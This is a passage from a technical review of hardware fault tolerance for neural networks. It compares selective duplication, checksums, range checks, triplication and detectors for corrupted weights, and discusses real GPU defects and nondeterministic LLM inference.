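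All the faults were bit flips that software injected into the outputs of ordinary layers. The classifier was trained on such faults, and Jiao and Yu acknowledge that real hardware faults may leave different traces. They recommend testing the method with records of real faults or with emulated hardware.

### When two fault-free runs disagree

For LLMs, an advantage of accepting the second output without a comparison is that the two runs don't have to match. Most chat services choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If one candidate has a probability of 60% and another has 40%, two fault-free runs will choose different tokens 48% of the time, so comparing their text would produce frequent false alarms.

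Random token selection is fairly easy to handle. The two copies can use the same seed, so they draw the same random numbers, or the system can compare their scores before it picks a token. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed doesn't control the arithmetic. A server groups requests into batches of varying size, and a GPU library may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. The same prompt can then receive slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

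A rounding difference usually doesn't change which token is chosen. But if the top two scores are almost equal, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this can happen even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A system that duplicates generation should therefore compare the copies after every token and have both continue from the same token. If it compared only the finished answers, one near-tie could make two fault-free runs look completely different.

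Generating the first token twice can have the same problem. The original pass processes the whole prompt and the second processes a single token, so the library may add the numbers in different orders. Huang and colleagues always picked the highest-scoring token, and they recommend the method for settings where the output is deterministic. They don't report how often the two copies disagreed without a fault. The rate is probably low, since only a near-tie for the highest score would cause a false alarm. But real faults are also rare, so false alarms could still outnumber them.

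Engineers can make the arithmetic independent of the batch, but this reduces throughput. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote GPU routines that always add in the same order, and produced 1,000 identical answers from Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput penalty of about 61.5% for the first version. That is far more overhead than generating one token twice, so adopting these routines just for that check makes little sense. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, support this approach, but operators mostly use it for debugging and verification.

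Other designs restrict the fixed arithmetic to the requests that need it. *Reproducible by Seed?* lists several, including one that processes each prompt separately and then generates tokens in batches of a fixed shape. *LLM-42* lets the GPU generate tokens by the fastest method, checks them with a reproducible calculation and rolls back if they differ. This check might also catch some hardware faults. It is designed to make output reproducible, though, so a mismatch alone wouldn't show whether a fault or ordinary rounding caused it.

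## When do other methods of protection do better?

Selective duplication leaves part of a network unchecked because repeating all the arithmetic takes too long. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The checksums mentioned earlier, also called algorithm-based fault tolerance, check it faster by comparing two sums instead of repeating the multiplication.

### Checking a multiplication with sums

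Take two small matrices and their product, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = AB = [19 22; 43 50].

The entries of C add up to 134. The same total can be worked out from A and B alone. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. If a fault changes the 22 in C to 30, its entries add up to 142, and the mismatch reveals the error.

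The original multiplication takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. A second run repeats all 12 operations and compares four pairs of numbers. The checksum takes 2 multiplications, 8 additions and one comparison, so it saves almost nothing at this size. The saving grows quickly with matrix size. With *n* rows and columns, a second run takes about 2n³ operations and a checksum about 3n². At *n* = 1,000, the second run takes about 2 billion operations and the checksum about 3 million.

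When a neural network multiplies two matrices, one of them usually holds the weights, so software can add them up once before deployment. The stored sum can also reveal a weight that has changed in memory. Duplication would miss this error because both runs would read the same changed weight.

A single total misses errors that cancel. If the 22 becomes 30 and the 43 becomes 35, C still adds up to 134. Kosaian and Rashmi assume at most one wrong entry per multiplication, although the neutron-beam tests described earlier often produced several. Random errors will rarely cancel exactly, and engineers can make this even rarer by adding more sums with different weightings.

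The saving can disappear in a fully connected layer that handles one input at a time, because the layer then multiplies a matrix by a single column. The traditional method checks both the row sums and the column sums of the output. When the output has only one column, the row check repeats the whole multiplication. In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues therefore keep only the column check. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 3,000 extra MACs instead of 2 million.

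They also avoid plain sums, because errors can cancel. Suppose one input feeds two outputs through weights of 3 and −3. An error in that input raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. Counting the second output twice prevents this cancellation.

### Why nonlinear steps often still need a second copy

Multiplying a sum by weights gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so checksums can verify matrix operations. Functions such as ReLU lack this property. Applying ReLU to 5 and −3 gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5, but applying it to their sum gives 2. Many designs therefore use checksums for the matrix operations and duplicate the rest.

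The work outside the matrix multiplication is a small share of the arithmetic, but protecting it can still take a lot of time on a simple processor. Sharif and colleagues work with microcontrollers, small chips found in drones, where switching between ordinary and duplicated code slows the program down, so they write the duplication into the layer's source code. The program copies each total from the matrix multiplication, rescales and clips both copies, and stores one result. It then reads that result back from memory and compares it with the other copy. Reading it back, together with a running sum of the storage positions, also catches some results stored at the wrong address.

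On a simulated processor running four small benchmark networks, this method had a lower time overhead than earlier checksum-and-duplication designs, by about 120 percentage points for a fully connected network, 20 for two CNNs and 2 for a third, with similar resilience. The saving was largest for the fully connected network because the old checksum repeated most of its work. Dropping the checks that guard single outputs roughly halved the remaining overhead for the CNNs. Dropping them is reasonable if only wrong predictions matter, because one wrong activation seldom changes the predicted class.

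### How much disagreement to allow

In 8-bit arithmetic, the two sums agree exactly. In floating point, a checksum needs a tolerance because it adds the numbers in a different order from the original multiplication. Two copies of a filter can avoid this difference by using the same routine.

In *FT-Transformer*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a narrow range of usable tolerances for 16-bit multiplications on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Tolerances below 0.4 flagged rounding differences as faults, while those above 0.5 missed some injected errors. They chose 0.48. Because this is a fixed amount rather than a percentage, it suits the size of the numbers in their tests, and engineers would need to recalibrate it for another model.

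### Choosing a checksum for each layer

Checksums can take noticeable time even though they add very few operations. The GPU may have to read the output again to sum it, and it usually runs a separate kernel for the final comparison. This matters most in layers where memory access already limits speed.

Kosaian and Rashmi therefore use two kinds of checksum. The global kind makes one sum over each whole matrix, which minimizes the extra arithmetic. In the thread-level kind, each GPU thread checks the small block of output it computes, using numbers it has already loaded. Threads repeat some of each other's sums, so this takes more arithmetic, but it adds no memory traffic.

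Before deployment, their software times every layer with both the thread-level check and the global check, and keeps the faster one. Layers with low arithmetic intensity, which leave the multipliers idle, generally get the thread-level check, and the others get the global one.

In tests of 14 networks in 16-bit arithmetic on a T4 GPU, choosing the protection method for each layer reduced the time overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with using global checksums for every layer. The overhead fell from 17% to 4.6% for Coral, a small video-filtering network, and from 5.3% to 3.5% for Wide-ResNet-50, a large image classifier. These figures do not measure the improvement over duplication.

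Kosaian and Rashmi compared thread-level checksums with the thread-level duplication described earlier, on square matrices from 32 to 2,048 wide. The checksums almost always added less time than duplication, even on small matrices that left the multipliers mostly idle. Kosaian and Rashmi had started with duplication and gave it up after these measurements.

Checksums are a serious challenge to selective duplication because they can take little time on a GPU and cover every multiplication in a layer without ranking its feature maps. Duplicating selected maps can also take little time, as the Jetson measurements showed, but it leaves the other maps unprotected, and choosing which to duplicate requires a long fault-injection campaign. However, Kosaian and Rashmi measured how long checksums take, not how well they detect faults, and they assume that the GPU's control circuits have their own protection.

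### Checksums for language models

Attention in transformers, the networks behind large language models, has a nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications. The first multiplication compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores. Softmax, the nonlinear step, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The second multiplication uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

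Dai and colleagues protect all three steps of attention inside one GPU kernel. Earlier methods used a separate kernel for each step and stored every score in memory, so a 40-gigabyte A100 ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens. The single kernel was on average 3.69 to 7.56 times as fast as the separate kernels, depending on the size of the attention layer.

The kernel also avoids duplicating softmax, which would have added 62.5% to attention time at the medium setting and 30.6% at the large one. Exponentials turn sums into products, so if two scores add up to 3, the product of their exponentials must be e³. This lets the checksum from the first multiplication check the exponentials too. The kernel checks the total that softmax divides by only for whether it lies within its possible range. Together, these checks added about 14% at both settings.

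Protecting all of attention added 13.9% to its running time on average. In simulations of four older models, including GPT-2 and BERT, with 512-token inputs, detecting errors in attention added 4.7% to inference time, and correcting a flipped bit in every attention calculation added 9.1%. The feed-forward layers, which do much of a transformer's arithmetic, would need separate checks.

At its best setting, the softmax check detected 97.2% of errors but also flagged 5.9% of correct results. These false alarms are far more frequent than real faults.

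*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes Flash-ABFT, a single check built into an accelerator. Each value vector gets one extra number, the sum of its elements, which the accelerator averages using the same weights as for the other elements. Suppose two value vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 6), with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (2.5, 5), which adds up to 7.5. Averaging the extra numbers, 3 and 9, also gives 7.5.

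The check was tested in simulations of one attention layer from each of four language models, with a 256-token input and 10,000 single faults injected per model. It detected 97% to 99% of the faults and missed 0.3% to 0.5%. The rest were false alarms caused by faults in the checking circuits. In 28-nanometre designs, the checker added an average of 4.55% to the area and 1.53% to the power, excluding memory.

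The detection rate seems too high, though, because both totals in the published algorithm use the same attention weights. If a fault changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the output becomes (2, 4) and both totals become 6, so the check passes. Some of the injected faults hit the stored queries, which determine those weights, so many of these faults should have gone undetected. A designer would be wise to check the multiplication of queries and keys separately.

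In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) run an accelerator below its normal voltage to save energy, which makes arithmetic errors common. An ordinary checksum would then trigger constant recalculation. Their circuit uses the checksum differences to estimate the size and frequency of the errors, and recalculates only when they are likely to harm the answer.

The simulations ran 8-bit language models on a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers in a 14-nanometre process. The checking circuits added about 1.4% to the area and 1.8% to the power. In one test, errors in the part of OPT-1.3B that computes keys raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. Energy use was 23% lower than with earlier methods, but only 2% to 3% lower for the more fragile layers that feed directly into normalisation. At normal voltage, errors are rare,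 so there would be hardly any recalculations to skip.

### Limiting values to a normal range

A range check is simpler than a checksum. It compares each value with limits seen in fault-free operation, then flags or clips anything outside them. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. If correct values in that layer never exceed 10, the software can replace the 32,768 with 10. The value is still wrong, but much less likely to change the network's answer.

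A range check depends on a number format that can hold far larger values than the network normally uses. Sharif and colleagues point out that the activations of an 8-bit network already span the whole range from −128 to 127, so a range check has nothing to exclude. The flip from 20 to 84 in the first example of a soft error would pass the check, and the clipping at the end of each 8-bit layer already removes anything too large for the range.

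Large language models often use 16-bit floating point, where range checks are more useful. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records the highest and lowest values in each protected layer while the model generates its first token, then doubles them to set the limits for every later token. It replaces values outside the limits with the nearest limit, and invalid numbers with zero.

They protect only layers whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without passing through an activation function or a scaling step, either of which would shrink a huge value. This rule comes from the model's structure, so applying it to a new model requires no fault injection.

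The method cut silent corruption by an average of 92.92% and added 3.42% to the running time across seven models of 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, three sets of questions and three types of bit flip. The highest overhead was 8.91%. In the worst case without protection, 9.79% of injected faults led to a wrong answer, and the method reduced this to 0.27%. Answers counted as corrupted only if their meaning was wrong.

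These results are excellent for so little work, but badly chosen limits can cause wrong answers even when there is no fault. Sun and colleagues tried limits taken from unrelated sets of text on a model that had answered every test question correctly, and between 1.09% and 1.81% of its answers became wrong. On unprotected models, an injected single-bit flip made 0.92% to 3.03% of answers wrong, but real faults affect a tiny share of runs, while bad limits apply to every run. Taking the limits from the current prompt reduces this risk, but without the doubling, one model did worse with even those limits than with no protection.

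The first token gets no range check, only the removal of invalid numbers. Sun and colleagues argue that generating this token takes less than 9% of the running time and that errors in this step seldom spoil a longer answer. Huang and colleagues found it the most vulnerable step, but some of their tasks scored the first token as the whole answer. Generating the first token twice and range-checking the rest would be a natural combination. This combination would still miss a wrong number at a later token if it fell within the limits. Sun and colleagues accept that systems that cannot tolerate any silent corruption may need duplication.

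### Repairing an error without a rerun

Selective triplication makes a second extra copy of each protected filter. For each activation in the protected maps, the system takes the value that at least two of the three versions produce. In the earlier example, with eight of 64 filters protected, the copies add 25% to the layer's MACs instead of 12.5%.

A correction layer tries to correct errors with only one extra copy of each filter. It merges each pair of output maps into one, but two copies can't provide a majority vote, so it needs another rule for choosing between values that differ. One option is to keep the value closer to zero, since the most harmful floating-point errors are usually very large. This rule keeps the correct value if a fault turns 0.5 into 32,768, but it keeps the wrong one if a fault in an 8-bit network turns 84 into 20. A correction layer therefore suits wide number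 formats better, and it should still report the mismatch.

Checksums can also repair an error if they locate it. In the first example, the second column of C should add up to 72. If the 22 becomes 30, the sum is 80, which is 8 too high. A second sum that counts the bottom row twice should be 122 but is 130, also 8 too high. Dividing the second difference by the first gives 1, so the error is in row 1, and subtracting 8 restores the 22. If the 50 had been 8 too high instead, the second difference would have been 16 and the ratio 2, which indicates row 2. Dai and colleagues use this method with eight interleaved sums per row. They can repair several errors in a row as long as no two fall in the same sum.

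A third copy rarely saves computation. Let *k* be the work it adds to every inference, *r* the work of a rerun and *p* the share of inferences with a mismatch. The third copy takes less work on average only if

k < p × r.

If the layer with the eight protected filters accounts for a tenth of the network's computation, the third copies add 1.25% to the work of every inference. Rerunning the whole network adds 100%, but only after a mismatch. The third copies would therefore save work only if more than one inference in 80 had a mismatch, and soft errors are far rarer than that.

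A deadline is a better reason to use a third copy. In the earlier camera example, a full rerun brings the total to 40 milliseconds, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames. Running two extra copies of those eight filters brings it to only about 20.5 milliseconds. Triplication also makes sense for small kernels, like those in the DenseNet201 study. For large matrix multiplications, a checksum that can locate the error should give the same protection with much less arithmetic.

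### Moving fragile layers to other hardware

A device with several accelerators could run a network's most sensitive layers on the most reliable accelerator, without duplicating any layers. *RAPID-DNN* uses a genetic search to look for such an arrangement. It first injects faults into each layer to find the two or three most sensitive, then concentrates on these when it tests each arrangement.

The tests used five CNNs in 16-bit fixed point, divided between models of two research accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA. With faults in 10% of the values, average accuracy was 57.30%, compared with 47.49% for an arrangement chosen only for speed and energy. Time rose by 2.38% and energy by 3.34%. Those two percentages are based on totals across all the networks, so VGG16, by far the slowest, dominates them. If each network counts equally, the average overheads are about 5.5% for time and 4.8% for energy.

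A fault in every tenth value is extreme. Even a rate of 1% is far above any normal rate of soft errors, and at that rate the gain was only 0.48 to 1.26 percentage points. It is also unclear why moving a layer helped. The paper describes its fault model as independent of the hardware and gives no separate fault rate for each accelerator. If both are equally prone to faults, changing where a layer runs shouldn't affect its accuracy. Moving layers makes sense where engineers have measured a real difference in reliability, but it doesn't detect faults, so the remaining errors are still silent.

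### Combining the methods

Mixed designs use each method where it adds the least overhead. Suppose convolutions take 95% of a network's running time. Protecting them with checksums that add 5% to their running time, and running everything else twice, would add about 10% in total. That is far less than full duplication, and every layer has some protection. The accelerator by Zhang and colleagues follows the same principle.

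Selective duplication keeps an advantage where engineers can't change the matrix routines. They can add duplicate filters to a model that runs on a closed library, and they need only an inference's scores to decide whether to rerun it. They can also run a checksum as a separate step, but it has to read the layer's data again.

The costs in the table come from different tests, so they indicate scale and not a ranking.

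| Method | Faults caught | Repair without a rerun | Cost | False alarms | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated feature maps (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Soft errors in the copied maps | No | 62% more MACs for 90% coverage | None in 8-bit arithmetic | The model's filters |
| Rerunning close calls (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Soft errors that leave a small gap between the top classes | No | 17% more MACs for 90% coverage | Nearly all reruns are unnecessary | The output scores |
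| Selective triplication | An error in one of three copies | Yes | Twice the protected part's work | None if the copies add in the same order | The model's filters or kernels |
| Duplicated filters with a correction layer | Errors in the copied maps | Often, but it can keep the wrong value | The protected part's work, plus merging | None if the copies add in the same order | The model's filters and layers |
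| Checksums chosen by layer (Kosaian and Rashmi) | Errors in matrix multiplication | Only with extra sums | 3.5% and 4.6% more time in two examples | Depend on the tolerance | The GPU's matrix routines |
| Protected attention kernel (Dai and colleagues) | Errors in attention, including softmax | Yes | 13.9% more attention time | 5.9% for the softmax check | The GPU's attention routine |
| Flash-ABFT (Titopoulos and colleagues) | Errors in averaging the value vectors | No | 4.55% more area, 1.53% more power | 0.6% to 2.7% of injected faults | The chip's design |
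| Checksums that ignore harmless errors (Xie and colleagues) | Large or frequent arithmetic errors | No | 1.4% more area, 1.8% more power | Fewer needless recalculations | The chip's design |
| Range checks (Sun and colleagues) | Values outside normal limits | Partly, by clipping | 3.42% more time | Can clip correct values | The software between layers |
| Placement on other hardware (*RAPID-DNN*) | None, but aims to make errors less harmful | No | 2.38% more time, 3.34% more energy | None | Several accelerators |
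| Checksums plus duplication (Sharif and colleagues) | Errors in matrix operations and the steps after them | No | 2 to 120 points less time overhead than earlier mixed designs | None expected in 8-bit arithmetic | The source code of each layer |

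## Which faults does selective duplication miss?

Selective duplication leaves much of the network without a copy, so it misses faults there. In the duplicated parts, the two results can match and still be wrong if both copies started from the same wrong number or the hardware made the same mistake both times. The comparison can also fail.

### A wrong number that feeds both copies

Suppose engineers duplicate the fourth layer of a network but not the third, and a fault in the third turns an activation of 20 into 84. The fourth layer multiplies it by a weight of 2 and gets 168 instead of 40. The copy receives the same 84 and also gets 168. The results match, so the system raises no alarm and the error continues towards the network's output.

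Duplicating the third layer too would catch this error, but the system would have to run that layer twice. Checksums usually need less extra computation, adding only a few percent to the running time in the earlier GPU examples. Neither method catches the error if the 20 changes to 84 in memory after the third layer's check has finished. Error-correcting memory is designed for that kind of fault.

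Selective duplication can miss faults outside the repeated calculation, as *TrainSDC* shows for training rather than inference. It repeats the calculation of queries and keys, and also checks for unusual changes in the size of the values as they pass through a block. Together, the two checks missed 797 of the 2,418 faults injected into the forward pass. None of the missed faults had directly corrupted the queries or keys.

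The missed faults occurred both before and after the repeated calculation. After it, 231 hit the attention scores or the weights that softmax makes from them, which the GPU calculates from queries and keys that have already passed the check. Corrupting 100,000 numbers per fault instead of ten didn't reduce the misses in these two steps, though it roughly halved them in the down-projection. Another 48 hit the step that rescales a block's input before the GPU calculates the queries and keys, so both copies used the same wrong numbers. All 48 corrupted only ten numbers each. Larger faults presumably changed the size of the values enough for the second check to flag them.

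Perfect detection inside the repeated part also did little for the model as a whole. With ten corrupted numbers per fault, Llama 3.2-1B finished with a perplexity 4.04 higher than in a run without faults, and still 4.00 higher with only the query-and-key check switched on. About half of the faults hit the backward pass, which that check doesn't cover. Adding the second check and a safeguard for the backward pass removed nearly all of the difference. The full set of protections lengthened a training step by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen3-0.6B.

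### A wrong weight in memory

If a flipped bit changes a stored weight from 3 to 67, running a layer or a whole inference twice doesn't reveal the fault, because both runs read 67 and get the same wrong result.

Copied filters are better at detecting this fault because each copy is stored separately in memory. If the original filter contains the 67 and the copy still has the 3, their feature maps can differ and expose the fault. Repeating the calculation won't clear the mismatch, so the system has to reload the weights from a clean source. The copies take up memory in proportion to what they protect. Copying eight of 64 filters adds 12.5% to that layer's weights, and copying all the weights doubles the memory they need.

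Mahmoud and colleagues assume that error-correcting memory protects stored weights. It usually does, but *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception that ByteDance engineers found while monitoring the training of large language models. On one GPU, a single bit of a stored 32-bit number changed without triggering the memory's error correction. The number was an intermediate value, but a weight in the same memory would have been exposed to the same fault.

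The stored checksums described earlier can catch such a change. *ESupNNet* warns that checksum methods for matrix operations don't necessarily protect a network's parameters. They miss this change if the software adds up the weights during inference, because the sum then includes the 67 and agrees with the wrong output. A sum stored before deployment still includes the 3, so it doesn't match the wrong output. For the fully connected layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the stored sums take up 0.1% as much space as the weights, and the column check adds 3,000 MACs per inference, or 0.15%.

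Software can also add up the weights from time to time and compare the total with a stored one. On the T4 GPU, this takes about as long as running the layer on one input. Doing it once every 1,000 inferences adds about 0.1% to inference time, but up to 1,000 answers could be wrong before the system finds the fault.

### A unit that makes the same mistake twice

Suppose a broken wire in a multiplier always sets one bit of the result to zero, so that 3 × 4 gives 4 instead of 12 (0100 instead of 1100 in binary). Repeating the multiplication on the same unit gives 4 again, so the copies match and the comparison misses the fault. A different multiplier would give 12 and expose it. Copied filters may run on a different multiplier, but engineers can't rely on this unless they control which multiplier runs each copy.

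The second unit can be on the same chip. Lei and colleagues traced one defect to the matrix circuits in a single section of a GPU, where the ordinary arithmetic circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. Running the copy on the ordinary circuits would have caught the error without extra hardware, but they are much slower at large matrix multiplications, and the comparison might need a tolerance.

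Running the duplicate on a second device gives stronger protection because the two devices share no circuits. This roughly doubles the hardware and energy needed for the duplicated work, and the system also has to send the layer's inputs to the second device.

Test inputs with known answers take far less work, but they find a defect only if it affects the results for those inputs. When Lei and colleagues examined eight machines with known defects, the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found only two of the eight, after running for hours. These were difficult cases, since all eight had passed screening before entering service.

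### A fault in the comparison

If a broken comparison reports a match every time, the duplicated layers lose their protection without any visible sign, whereas engineers would soon notice constant mismatches. A wrong memory address, which Chai and colleagues found to be a fairly common source of silent corruption on GPUs, could cause these false matches by making the software read the original feature map twice and compare it with itself.

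A soft error in the comparison rarely matters, because it hides an error only if a second soft error corrupts one of the copies in the same inference. But a lasting fault in the comparison can hide every later error. The simplest safeguard is a regular self-test, in which the software compares two different values and confirms that the comparison reports a mismatch. This test takes almost no time.

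Duplicating the comparison also takes little compute. In the earlier example of eight copied filters, running the check a second time, preferably on another unit, adds less than 0.2% to the work of computing the copies.

The same applies to checking circuits built into a chip. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) estimates the extra hardware needed to protect the small circuit that decides whether a network's weights have changed. Using three of these circuits and a majority vote would add 0.086 square millimetres, less than 4% of the area of the smallest accelerator in the study. An error-correcting code would add 12.5% to the circuit's memory, but that memory is only a few kilobytes.

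### What defective GPUs do

Most studies in this field flip one random bit once. Two ByteDance papers, presented at the operating systems conference OSDI in July 2026, instead describe GPUs that malfunctioned in use. Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026). Some GPUs may appear in both papers, and both papers concern training.

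Each of the 18 incidents recurred on the same GPU, so none appears to have been a passing soft error. But they didn't recur every time. One defective GPU ran the same small training job 50 times and went wrong only once. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had first exposed each defect, the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from all of them to one in 100 million.

The errors also depended on the calculation. In 32-bit matrix multiplication, one GPU gave wrong results only for inputs in certain ranges, while two others gave wrong results in every range tested. Some errors changed a result by less than 0.001 and others by thousands. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues found wrong values in groups of four, repeated at regular intervals across the output, a pattern that a single flipped bit in one activation models poorly.

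For duplication on the same device, the important question is whether the second run goes wrong too. Suppose a defect affects each run with probability *p*, independently of the other run, and always produces the same wrong result. Both runs then go wrong with probability *p*², so among the cases where the first run is wrong, the comparison misses

p² / p = p.

The comparison misses one wrong result in 100 if *p* is 1%, and all of them if *p* is 100%. Repetition therefore easily catches a defect that rarely affects the result, much as it catches a soft error, but it can't catch one that always does.

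The real figures could be better or worse than this. One faulty GPU gave three different wrong answers to the same multiplication, so two wrong runs might still disagree. But defects may also come and go, as with one GPU that passed all its tests after a restart and failed again a month later. If a defect stays active for a while, a repeat run moments later is more likely to go wrong too.

The incidents suggest that repeating a calculation on the same device is worthwhile. Lei and colleagues caught 12 of the 18 by comparing a calculation with a repeat that training would have performed anyway. But this method can't find a defect that makes exactly the same mistake every time, so the count may leave out such defects. Checksums and related warnings caught the other six. The system confirms a checksum alarm by replaying the calculation and looking for a different result. The replay probably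 runs on the same GPU, in which case it would also miss a perfectly repeatable error. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that the system didn't monitor.

Repetition can also catch an error without revealing that the chip is defective. If the defect rarely causes errors, a third run after a mismatch will usually be correct, and the system may then classify the event as a soft error. Operators should therefore record mismatches by device, because soft errors should be spread across the fleet, whereas a defective chip will appear in the log repeatedly. Removing such chips seems to help, since 13 of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the monitoring period.

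Zheng and colleagues instead compare results across devices. When training looks suspicious, they give two halves of the cluster the same data and use a third group of machines to settle any disagreement. The comparison adds less than 4% to the running time and finds the group containing the faulty GPU in fewer than 100 training steps. An inference service could do something similar by repeating 1% of its requests on another GPU, which would add about 1% to its work. That would eventually expose a defect that spoils many answers, but probably not one that appears once in 100 million runs.

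### When someone chooses the fault

Coverage figures based on random faults don't apply to a deliberate attack. A scheme that catches 90% of random errors might catch none of an attacker's, because an attacker who knows which layers are duplicated can target the others or change weights that both copies read. Rahaman and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced an image network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

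Storing the two copies separately makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to change both in the same way. A stored checksum also makes an attack harder if the attacker can't alter it. Two methods from 2026 check for the effects of changed weights instead, and don't need a second copy of the network.

| | *ESupNNet* | Rahaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it monitors | The pattern of the final class scores | Statistics on each layer's activations |
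| Faults tested | Random bit flips in weights and other parameters | Random and deliberate bit flips in weights |
| Detection | 91–95% of wrong answers caused by one flip | 88–98% for image networks, 74–95% for language models |
| False alarms | 2.6–12% of correct answers | 3–4% in most tests |
| Cost | 0.32–1.13% more parameters | About 10% more time, under 3% more energy, under 4% more area |
| Response | Reload the weights and repeat the inference | Reset unusual weights to the layer's average |

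*BARE-AI* is the more relevant of the two to security, because its tests included attacks designed to keep the activations looking normal. It detected at least 93.8% of those attacks on two image networks. It detected only 70% to 75% of flips in a floating-point number's fraction bits, which barely change the value, with false alarms on 10% to 15% of clean runs.

However, the detection accuracy and hardware overhead figures are for different detectors. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy in software, using a combination of three machine-learning models. They calculated the overhead for a much smaller neural network meant to imitate that combination, and they don't report how accurately the smaller one detects attacks. The repair step raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2-1B from 22% to only 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. Reloading the weights from a clean copy would restore them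 exactly, so the detector is probably more useful than the repair step.

*ESupNNet* didn't test deliberate attacks. An attacker who knew about the second network could look for changes that produce a wrong answer with a normal pattern of scores. The paper's fault injection also used a 16-bit format that can't hold values beyond about 32, so the results don't cover the very large weights that a flipped bit can create in floating point.

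False alarms would be a problem for both methods. With a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, a 3% false alarm rate means nearly one false alarm every second, and reloading all the weights each time would be impractical. Since a corrupted weight stays corrupted, a system could wait for several alarms close together before reloading, although similar frames may also trigger several false alarms in a row.

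### When an old ranking stops being right

Even without an attacker, engineers can protect the wrong parts if the network or its surroundings have changed. Retraining a network without changing its structure keeps each feature map's share of the MACs the same, but it changes the weights and therefore the chance that an error reaches the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues studied only trained networks and didn't test how much retraining changes a ranking.

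New inputs can have the same effect without any change to the network. Suppose an error in one feature map changes the answer on 5% of images with a bicycle and 0.1% of the others. If 1% of images contain a bicycle, the error changes about 0.15% of all answers. If the car moves to a city where 20% do, that rises to about 1.1%, roughly seven times as high, and the map may belong much further up the list. The successful test on held-back images couldn't reveal this, because those images had much the same mixture of subjects.

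The evidence on quantisation is more encouraging, though thin. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three kinds of error in AlexNet, testing one on the original 32-bit network and two on the 8-bit version, and the ranking hardly changed. They call this a limited study, and the 32-bit test left out the very large errors that make floating-point faults dangerous.

Quantisation can also change which faults occur. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in six number formats on four defective GPUs. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit floating-point formats, but two gave wrong results with 8-bit integers. A network that ran correctly on those two GPUs could start producing errors after engineers converted it to 8-bit integers.

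On some hardware, faults may not arise in proportion to MACs. Six of the 23 defective GPUs first showed an error in a kernel that normalises values, calculates averages or moves numbers to new positions. These kernels perform few or no MACs, so a ranking based on MACs would place them near the bottom. A chip can also develop a defect long after testing. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use.

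For language models, *TrainSDC* offers some evidence that a ranking of vulnerable components can be stable. During training, errors in queries and keys did the most lasting damage in two small models with different designs. In one of them, this held when the researchers made faults a tenth as frequent, moved them to another layer or changed how many numbers each fault corrupted. Errors elsewhere in the block, including the feed-forward layers, caused larger immediate changes in the loss, but these faded as training continued. Inference has no later training steps to repair the damage, so the immediate effect matters more, and using the training ranking to choose what to duplicate would probably protect the wrong part of the block.

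Repeating the full analysis is practical for a network like ResNet50. With the ΔLoss metric, 384 injections per feature map, or about 10 million in total, would take about seven hours at the speed reported in *HarDNN*.

A quicker test can show whether a new ranking is needed. If the old analysis predicted 90% coverage, engineers can inject random faults into the updated network until 100 of them have changed the answer. About 90 of those should have started in duplicated maps. A count of 85 could be chance, but 75 would mean the ranking is out of date. If one fault in 200 changes the answer, the test takes about 20,000 injections. The test should use new inputs from where the system will run, and it can't detect a change in where the hardware's faults arise.
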